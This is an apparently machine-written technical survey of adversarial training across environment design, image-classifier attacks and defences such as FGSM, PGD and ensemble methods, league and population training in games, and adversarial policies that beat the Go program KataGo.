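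The evidence so far favors adversarial environment design when revealing environments are rare and regret is easy to estimate. In other cases, it seldom does better than randomization. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that leading regret-based methods did no better than domain randomization at teaching four simulated robots to navigate together. In the single-robot version of the task, they traced the problem to the estimates of regret, which followed the robot's success rate more than its room for improvement. As a result, much of the training used environments the robot had already mastered. When they replaced these estimates with the robot's true failure rate on environments known to be solvable, the approach worked well.

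Their alternative needs no adversary network. By default, it draws 5,000 random environments, measures the robot's success rate $p$ in each, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest $p(1-p)$. This number is largest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Half the training then uses these environments, and the other half uses new random ones.

Rutherford and colleagues tested robots on 10,000 random solvable environments. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates, but the new method did better on the environments where each robot was weakest. The method can't find environments that random drawing is very unlikely to produce. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation when the space of environments is vast.

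Many alternatives to randomization still rely on it. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes a standard replay method that alternates between stored high-regret environments and new ones drawn at random. PAIRED doesn't need random draws, but its adversary is harder to train. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that several changes, including a bonus for less predictable behavior, raised PAIRED's performance to about that of the replay methods. Researchers are still working on how to estimate regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes an adversary that builds the environment in response to what the agent currently observes.

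*Taming the Adversary* compares training against adversaries that apply forces with domain randomization. The adversarially trained controllers became more robust to both forces and changes in mass, most clearly on a double pendulum, even though their training never varied the mass.

Randomization also helps much larger models. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested it on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Of the individual factors, varying the camera position and table height helped most on real robots, but varying everything at once, including lighting, background and clutter, worked best.

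*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applied the idea to language models that use software tools by training a 3-billion-parameter model on randomly disturbed tasks. The disturbances didn't include errors while a tool was running, yet training reduced the performance lost to such errors by 8.4 percentage points, or about 27%. This is probably because the model learned to keep retrying when something went wrong, which helps with many kinds of failure.

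## Ensembles and stronger attacks in image classification

An adversary in robot control usually needs millions of steps to learn a new attack, but an algorithm that uses an image classifier's gradients needs only a few steps per picture. Researchers can therefore make the attack stronger and test whether they still need several attackers.

"Ensemble" can mean two things in this field. In an ensemble of attack sources, several models supply altered pictures for training one classifier, much as an adversary population supplies varied attacks for training one robot. In an ensemble of defenders, the system under attack is a group of classifiers that combine their answers.

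### Single-step attacks and gradient masking

Write $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label, $L(x,y)$ for the classifier's loss, which is high when the answer is wrong, and $\varepsilon$ for the most that the attacker may change any pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right).$$

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient to determine whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, then moves the pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This would be the worst change allowed if the loss rose in a straight line. The attack calculates only one gradient, so it is fast enough for training on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

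Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a classifier can reach a low loss on such attacks in two ways. It can become robust to every change within the limit, or its loss can curve so sharply around each picture that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the attack misses harmful changes that still exist nearby. The second outcome, called gradient masking, is possible because the attack depends on the same weights that training adjusts, so training can lower the loss by making the attack weaker.

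The team found gradient masking in a version of the classifier Inception v3 that two team members had earlier helped train on single-step attacks. These attacks used a variant of FGSM that pushes each picture toward the class the model considers least likely. They made the ordinary Inception v3 misclassify 69.6% of test pictures, but the hardened version only 26.6%. When the team added a small random step before the gradient step, keeping the total change within the same limit, the hardened model's error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so the gradient near the original picture was a worse guide than a random direction. On the ordinary model, two gradient steps worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step.

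An attacker can also compute an attack on one model and use it on another, which is called a transferred attack. Attacks computed on the undefended Inception v4 made the hardened model misclassify 36.3% of pictures, more than attacks computed on the hardened model itself. Attacks computed on the hardened model were also unusually weak against other models. They made Inception v4 misclassify 31.1% of pictures, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3. If the hardened model had only learned to resist familiar attacks, attacks computed on it should have remained effective against other models.

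### Borrowing attacks from other models

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training attacks from other models whose weights are frozen, so nothing the defender learns can weaken those attacks. For each batch of pictures, the program picks the defender or one of the frozen models as the source of the attack and replaces half the pictures with altered ones.

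The team tested the resulting models with 20 transferred attacks, made by running five attack methods on each of three models left out of training and on all three together. They also ran the single-step attack with full access to the defender's weights (white-box access). The table shows error rates in percent.

| Classifier | Source of training attacks | Unaltered pictures | White-box single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
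|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| | Itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| | Itself and two fixed models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| | Itself and three fixed models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| | Itself | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| | Itself and two fixed models | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Adding attacks from two fixed models to Inception v3's training cut its error on the worst transferred attack by almost seven points. Adding a third fixed model cut the error by only another 0.6 points, and made Inception v3 much weaker against white-box single-step attacks because fewer of its training attacks were its own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from generating attacks separately from the model being trained, and that greater diversity adds only a little. That seems right, though they didn't train a model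 with just one fixed source, which would have measured the effect of separation alone. The models with fixed sources also trained for longer, which may explain some of their improvement.

Ensemble adversarial training helped very little against stronger white-box attacks. Models trained this way did about as badly as the earlier hardened model when the attacker took several steps or began with a random step. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested one such model against an attacker with partial knowledge of the system. The model classified only 1.84% of images correctly under DeepFool, a multi-step attack.

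Transferred attacks soon improved too. A multi-step attack often overfits to the model it is computed on and fails against others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, made such attacks transfer better by using momentum, which adds each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones and so keeps the attack moving in a steady direction. They also computed each attack on six models at once and tested it on a seventh, held-out model that had gone through ensemble adversarial training. The attack fooled the seventh model on 23% to 40% of pictures, depending on which model was held out. Without momentum, the same attack fooled it on 10% to 19%. So attackers, as well as defenders, benefit from using varied source models.

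### Teams of defenders

A competition at the 2017 NIPS conference tested dozens of defenses against every submitted attack and ranked them by average accuracy. The winning entry, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), used 14 kinds of attack to train a filter for each of four classifiers, then averaged the classifiers' outputs. Its average accuracy was 95.3%, but Tramèr and colleagues report that its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% on some attacks. The defense with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image and passed it to a single classifier, the Inception ResNet v2 produced by ensemble adversarial training.

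Attacks kept improving after the contest. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports an attack with an average success rate of 73.0% against the contest's top defenses and baselines, compared with 66.4% for the contest's winning attack.

Averaging several classifiers doesn't stop an attacker who knows all of them, because the average is itself a larger classifier with gradients. The momentum attack fooled the average of its six source models on more than 99% of pictures. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, add that if each of two classifiers is robust to a different type of change, the two combined may be robust to neither. For example, if one withstands slight noise and the other withstands small rotations, rotating a picture may make the first so confident in a wrong answer that it outweighs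 the second.

An ensemble of classifiers helps if no single change to a picture fools all its members, or if the system can identify which member to use. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, rotating a picture left black areas at its edges. A system could send pictures with such areas to the classifier that handles rotations and all others to the one that handles noise. Its average accuracy over the two types of attack would match that of using the right classifier for each. This doesn't guarantee the highest worst-case accuracy, since an attacker who knows the rule may find a way to get a picture sent to the wrong classifier.

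### One strong attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, present the strongest counterexample to the idea that robustness needs many adversaries. They used a single attack algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the permitted limits and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\right)\right).$$

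Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel past the limit back to it. PGD recalculates the gradient after every step, so a misleading gradient at the original picture hinders it much less.

The team trained classifiers only on pictures altered by PGD, computing a new attack each time a picture came up. A theorem by John Danskin implies that if the attack is the worst one allowed, a training step that lowers the loss on that attack also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem gives no such assurance for weaker attacks, which is why the attack should be strong. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

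On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained against seven-step PGD got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels, its accuracy was 50.0% against seven-step PGD, 45.8% against a 20-step version, and 46.8% against an attack that used a different loss function. Single-step and transferred attacks reduced accuracy less. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and at least 89.3% against every attack of the permitted type that the team tried.

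Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures to see whether it was missing stronger attacks. The runs produced many altered pictures that were far apart from one another, but nearly all raised the loss by about the same amount. More attackers of this kind would therefore have found different attacks but hardly any stronger ones. The researchers conjecture that a classifier robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies on gradients.

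Unlike the slow adversary in the crosswind example, PGD attacks the defender's current weights from scratch each time. This brings it close to an exact worst-case search, which would make a population of attackers unnecessary. Its random starting points also give the defender a wide range of attacks, even though a single algorithm produces them.

The experiments didn't compare PGD with a group of attackers at equal compute, so several attackers might still have done slightly better. Strong attacks also have drawbacks. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every picture, although they could learn the task without an attack. Each extra attack step also requires another gradient calculation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the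 compute for each training step by nine.

### Robustness scores since 2017

Researchers now usually test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one method that uses no gradients. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack tends to be about one percentage point lower than under 40-step PGD. That is good evidence for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, because models trained against one attack algorithm lose little accuracy when tested against a more varied set.

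Scores on CIFAR-10 have risen a lot within the same limits. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with ten-step PGD, a larger network and 300 million synthetic training pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the best results on the public leaderboard RobustBench as 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 62.12% for ImageNet, where the limit is half as large. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024. Developers of both top models added a processing step, described in *MeanSparse* (2024), after adversarial training. When the step's inventors tested a small network with an attack designed to get around it, the attack reduced the benefit but did not remove it.

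Larger networks and more data account for much of this progress but may not extend it much further. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. People also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures because about a tenth no longer looked like their original class, which would make a perfect score meaningless.

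The robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel found that the accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models with this limit averages 12 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and about 7.6 points below that of ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design. The system with the smallest drop, 4.3 points, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, so combining classifiers can help accuracy.

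A network can still overfit, either to the attack used in training or to the training pictures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that when a network is trained on ten-step PGD, a multi-step attack, its accuracy under attack on new pictures can peak partway through training and then fall. This is mainly overfitting to the training pictures, since the test used the same kind of attack. More training pictures might fix it, but it isn't clear that more attackers would.

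With fast, single-step training, the defender can still suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), this happened in about half the runs of an otherwise strong method. After the researchers added a safeguard, all four of their runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The only method in their comparison that scored higher was a multi-step one that needed several times as much computation. So a single-step attack can be enough to train a fairly robust small network if something prevents the collapse.

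### Training for several types of change

All of these scores hold only for an attacker that keeps to one type of change. The limit on each pixel is called an $\ell_\infty$ limit. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of all the changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels drastically. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes and falls between the two. Each limit defines a different threat model, and gaining robustness under one can reduce robustness under another.

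Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple artificial task. The classifier must predict whether the answer is $+1$ or $-1$ from one strong feature, which usually equals the answer, and many weak features, which are each slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 in the direction of the answer and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages 200 in that direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

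An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 barely affects the strong feature, but moves the sum of the weak features by 400, reversing its sign. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 barely affects the sum, but can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$. A classifier that relies on either kind of feature therefore resists one attacker but fails against the other. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, which is the error rate of always giving the same answer, so no amount of variety in training could help here. Real pictures contain many more kinds of features, so the conflict is usually milder.

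They then trained classifiers on real pictures in two ways. Average training uses an attack of every type on each picture, and worst-case training uses only the attack that causes the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, a classifier trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks got 71.0% of pictures right under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but 16.4% when the attacker could choose either type. Average training raised the second figure to 59.4%, and worst-case training raised it to 61.1%. A classifier that matched each single-type classifier on its own attack type could have reached 66.2%. Across their experiments, covering several types usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with specializing in one. The computation needed for training also grew in proportion to the number of types.

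Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, suspected that part of the drop came from running a separate attack for each type. They built a single attack that can switch between types at each step. It tries an $\ell_\infty$, an $\ell_2$ and an $\ell_1$ move, brings each result back within its own limit, and keeps the one with the highest classifier loss. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that each classifier got right. In the last column, a picture counts as right only if every attack of every type failed.

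| Training attacks | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Three separate attacks, average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Three separate attacks, worst case | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
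| One combined attack | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Training on the combined attack produced the most accurate classifier when the attacker could choose any type. On unaltered pictures, that classifier was 3.5 points less accurate than one from average training, and about two points less accurate than one trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone. On MNIST, training on the combined attack gave 58.4% accuracy against all types, compared with 42.1% for worst-case training and 34.9% for average training.

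Worst-case training should have beaten the other simple method on both datasets, because it directly optimizes the score in the last column. Its failure to do so on CIFAR-10 must come from imperfect attacks or training. Both methods were also hard to tune. On MNIST, worst-case training scored above 40% in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, whereas the combined attack scored above 50% in about 40% of them. Training therefore worked better with one adversary that could use all three kinds of perturbation than with three adversaries limited to one kind each.

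Multi-step attacks don't always prevent gradient masking, either. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST classifier on all three types, and it seemed robust to gradient-based attacks, but attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, and the network had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. This defends well against small changes to every pixel, but a larger change to one pixel can cross the threshold. The gradient is zero until the pixel crosses it, so the gradient can't guide an attack toward that change.

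### Attacks outside the training limits

The same thresholds can make a model seem more robust than it is to attacks it never trained on. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST classifier, trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, also resisted large $\ell_2$ changes, but they tested this with PGD, which relies on gradients. Maini and colleagues trained a classifier of the same design and also tested it with attacks that use no gradients. Its accuracy under $\ell_2$ attack was 13.6%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likewise concludes that PGD training protects mainly against the types of adversary used in training.

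Some robustness carries over between similar types of attack. In the table above, training on $\ell_2$ attacks alone gave 46.6% accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks. Almost none may carry over between very different types. Tramèr and Boneh's figures imply that their CIFAR-10 classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise got only about 9% of pictures right when an attacker could rotate and shift them slightly, compared with 5.9% for a classifier with no adversarial training. The classifier trained on rotations and shifts got 0% right under $\ell_\infty$ noise.

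A robust model can also fail against larger changes of a type it was trained on. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST classifier fell sharply soon after the change per pixel exceeded its training limit of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining with higher limits didn't work. Above 0.5, no defense is possible because the attacker can turn every picture the same shade of gray.

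Training on each type of attack separately leaves out attacks that combine types. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who could, for example, use half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise on the same picture. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on both types got 65.7% right when the attacker had to choose one, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise made much less difference.

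Recent work tries to find such gaps earlier. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing system, runs attacks under all three limits on models from RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard, because a model can score well under one limit and fail under another.

For image classifiers, a trainer who knows what the attacker may change should first make the attack stronger, and add other attackers mainly when that takes too much computation or doesn't work. Adding other attackers did help against $\ell_1$ attacks. The $\ell_1$ attack used in training was so easy to mask that the classifier trained only on it kept just 7.9% accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks, while average training on all three types gave 54.0%. If the attacker may use several types of change, training has to include them all, since even a perfect search for harmful noise will never produce a rotation.

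## Populations of opponents in competitive games

PGD computes a new worst-case attack on images at every training step, but this is impractical in games, where each attack is a whole strategy. Game-playing systems therefore usually train by self-play, against their own latest version. Self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving, which is one reason some trainers keep a population of opponents.

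### Keeping past opponents

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player repeatedly learns the best response to its own latest version. If it starts with rock, it moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The fourth version is identical to the first, and every version always loses to some opponent. A trainer who compared only successive versions would think the player was steadily improving, because each version always beats the one before it.

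Fictitious play, a method from 1951, keeps all the past versions and responds to their average. If the past versions consist of $r$ rocks, $p$ papers and $s$ scissors, the total score of each move against them is

$$\text{rock: } s-p,\qquad \text{paper: } r-s,\qquad \text{scissors: } p-r.$$

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock and then always plays the best response to a random draw from its own past moves. The best response is paper after one rock, and still paper after one rock and one paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors tie. If the player changes its move whenever there is a tie, its first nine moves are one rock, two papers, three scissors and three rocks, in that order. An opponent who faces a random draw from these nine moves can gain at most 1/9 of a point per game on average, and after $n$ moves at most $1/n$.

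The latest move still cycles, and a player who used only that move would be as exploitable as before, but the mixture improves. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. That guarantee assumes good responses, and Czempin and Gleave point out that reinforcement learning may never find a good response in a large game.

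### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives an early, weak opponent as much weight as a strong recent one. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in which the trainer can choose the weights by measuring how the policies do against each other. It works as follows:

1. Each player starts with one policy, which acts at random.
2. The program plays every pairing of policies and records the average scores in a table.
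3. It treats the table as a small game, in which choosing a policy counts as one move, and calculates a probability for each policy.
4. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities. The opponents stay frozen while it learns.
5. The program adds the new policies to the table and returns to step 2.

If step 3 puts all the weight on the newest policy, the method cycles like the rock-paper-scissors player. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from an equilibrium of the table give an older method called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock, adds paper, then adds scissors, and stops because nothing beats an equal mix of all three. Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle can also end up listing every strategy in larger games, although the equilibria of many games use far fewer.

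An equilibrium may also give some policies zero probability, so new policies never train against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a minimum probability.

A parallel version of this method produced the smaller laser-tag losses in the swap test. On the largest map, three levels of policies cut the loss from 71.7% to 24.6%, five levels to 15.6%, and ten levels to 15.0%. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels, and each additional level required training another policy for each player.

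In a small poker game, PSRO at first reduced exploitability faster than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but fictitious play eventually reached lower exploitability. PSRO's players won more against a set of fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO may trade some precision in finding the equilibrium for players that adapt better to a range of opponents.

Training a new policy in every round and playing out all the pairings takes a lot of computation. Researchers are still trying to reduce it, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026).

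### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar trained in a population, called the league, that included agents whose only job was to find weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues started every agent from a network that imitated human players, because random exploration would almost never discover a complete new StarCraft strategy. The league regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as further opponents, and held almost 900 players after 44 days. It trained three kinds of agent:

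- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, learned to beat the whole league. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against all past players, and the rest mainly against past players they could no longer beat and past exploiters.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. After beating all three in more than 70% of games, or running out of time, an exploiter joined the league as a frozen opponent and started again from the human-imitating network.
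- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They sometimes started again too.

Resetting an exploiter's weights encourages variety, because otherwise it might keep refining one attack. An exploiter's strategy can be easy to beat, since it only has to expose a weakness in its opponent.

When a main agent trained against past players, it met the difficult ones more often. Its chance of playing a given opponent was proportional to $(1-x)^k$, where $x$ is the probability that the agent beats that opponent and a larger $k$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. For example, if the agent beats three opponents 99%, 90% and 30% of the time, then with $k=2$ it plays 98% of its games against the last one, compared with one third under fictitious play. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation of max-min training.

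The team compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of the game. The table shows each agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
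| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong player that lost the ability to beat its earlier versions. Fictitious play prevented much of this forgetting but produced a weaker player, at least within the experiment's budget. Combining self-play with games against past opponents that were hard to beat avoided both problems.

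Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. This is good evidence that opponents with different goals help. But every exploiter is another agent to train, so some of the improvement may come from extra compute.

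AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played them under anonymous accounts, so they couldn't study it and develop a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

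### Attackers that beat players trained against past versions

The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents, much as in fictitious play. New attackers still beat many of them. A pool of past opponents contains only strategies that came up during training, and these probably did not include the attackers' tactic of lying on the ground.

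However, unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the robots. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in both the runner's game and sumo wrestling. In sumo, where a player loses by falling over, a trained attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of its three victims fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Attackers beat the other two victims in only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

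Hardening the runner against one attacker did not stop a repeated attack, and it made the runner forget how to play against an ordinary blocker. Training on both opponents reduced the forgetting, but the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. The attacker that tripped the hardened runner also beat the original runner, so the retraining had left an existing weakness in place rather than creating a new one.

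Gleave and colleagues proposed adding new opponents to the pool throughout training and letting agents practice for long periods against a fixed opponent. Czempin and Gleave later tested a simpler kind of population.

### Training against up to 80 opponents

Czempin and Gleave trained a defender against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents and training the defender, keeping the other side frozen. They gave every opponent as many training steps as the defender, so a larger population didn't mean weaker opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues instead divided a fixed number of steps among their adversaries.

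They used two simple games. In the first, a version of laser tag, each player gains a point for tagging the other and loses one for being tagged. In the second, Simple Push, one of two landmarks is the target, and each player tries to be closer to it than the other. Only one player knows which landmark is the target, so the other has to infer it from that player's movements and can be misled. They trained the uninformed player as the defender.

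At first, attackers couldn't exploit defenders trained by self-play in Simple Push. The team then added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless signals. The best strategy is to ignore it, but attackers succeeded when the channel offered at least 50 different signals, the number used in the main experiments.

For each setting, the team trained five defenders for 25 million steps and froze them. It then trained three new attackers against each defender for up to 50 million steps, starting from different random seeds. The team measured robustness mainly by how long the average attacker took to start outscoring the defender.

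In laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore defenders trained by self-play. Other defenders trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the attackers longer, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the populations grew. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps against defenders trained with 80 opponents as against those trained by self-play.

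The delay was temporary, and attackers that kept training eventually outscored the population-trained defenders on average. Against self-play defenders, the attackers' average score fell after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training attackers against the self-play defenders was unstable. The decline is poor evidence of protection because a real attacker could save its best version. The self-play defenders also varied widely, with some easy to beat and others naturally robust.

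In Simple Push, attackers scored almost twice as much against self-play defenders as those defenders' training opponents had. Against population-trained defenders, attackers had to train for at least as many steps as the defender had before they did better than its training opponents, and their advantage was still small after 50 million steps. But populations of 4, 8 and 16 opponents gave no significant improvement over two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, whereas laser tag allows more variation.

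We can't tell from the laser-tag results whether the variety of opponents or the extra compute helped. Training a defender and $n$ opponents takes $n+1$ times as many steps as the defender's training alone. With 80 opponents, that comes to 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion. Czempin and Gleave didn't give self-play the same total number of steps, or train one opponent for 80 times as long. They argue, plausibly, that self-play usually stops improving once it has converged, so a population is a way to use extra compute.

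In Simple Push, training with two opponents took three times as many steps as the defender's own training, and training with 16 took 17 times as many. The defenders were about equally robust, so the extra compute for more than two opponents didn't help. The improvement from self-play to two opponents may still be partly due to extra compute, because the team didn't run self-play for three times as long. The team also didn't measure how different the opponents were, so the experiments are better evidence about the number of opponents than about their variety.

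### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Both of those games are simple, and the robots were not especially skilled. Go is a harder test for attackers because the best programs are far stronger than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. Every result below depends on the number of search steps per move, called visits. By one estimate, KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits.

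The team trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones. Its first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

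The team then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% at 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

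The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Repeated defense and attack

KataGo's developer responded by starting some of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits. After further training against defended versions, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

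Tseng and colleagues tested further attacks on KataGo. Against the December 2023 version, a cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another attacker found a weakness that didn't involve rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

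The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024 the gift attack won no games at 512 visits, but Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which used larger, oblong rings. It won most games even at 65,536 visits.

The team also ran its own repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the frozen defender. Games from all the earlier rounds stayed in the defender's training data, so it could keep learning from old attackers. The table shows how often attackers won before and after new attacks, with KataGo's visits in parentheses.

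| Defended program | Attacker it had trained to resist | Newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Defender after nine rounds | Under 5% (256) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |

The number of search visits differs within two of the rows, but more search usually makes KataGo harder to beat, so the true increases are probably larger than they look.

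The nine-round defender also became worse at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the version of KataGo its training started from when both used 4,096 visits.

### What the successive attackers missed

All the attackers in the nine rounds descended from the original cyclic attacker and attacked rings of stones. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. By the end, the defender could beat every attacker it had trained against, but it had not learned a general defense. A human player can defend against most of these attacks with one method, which is to capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring.

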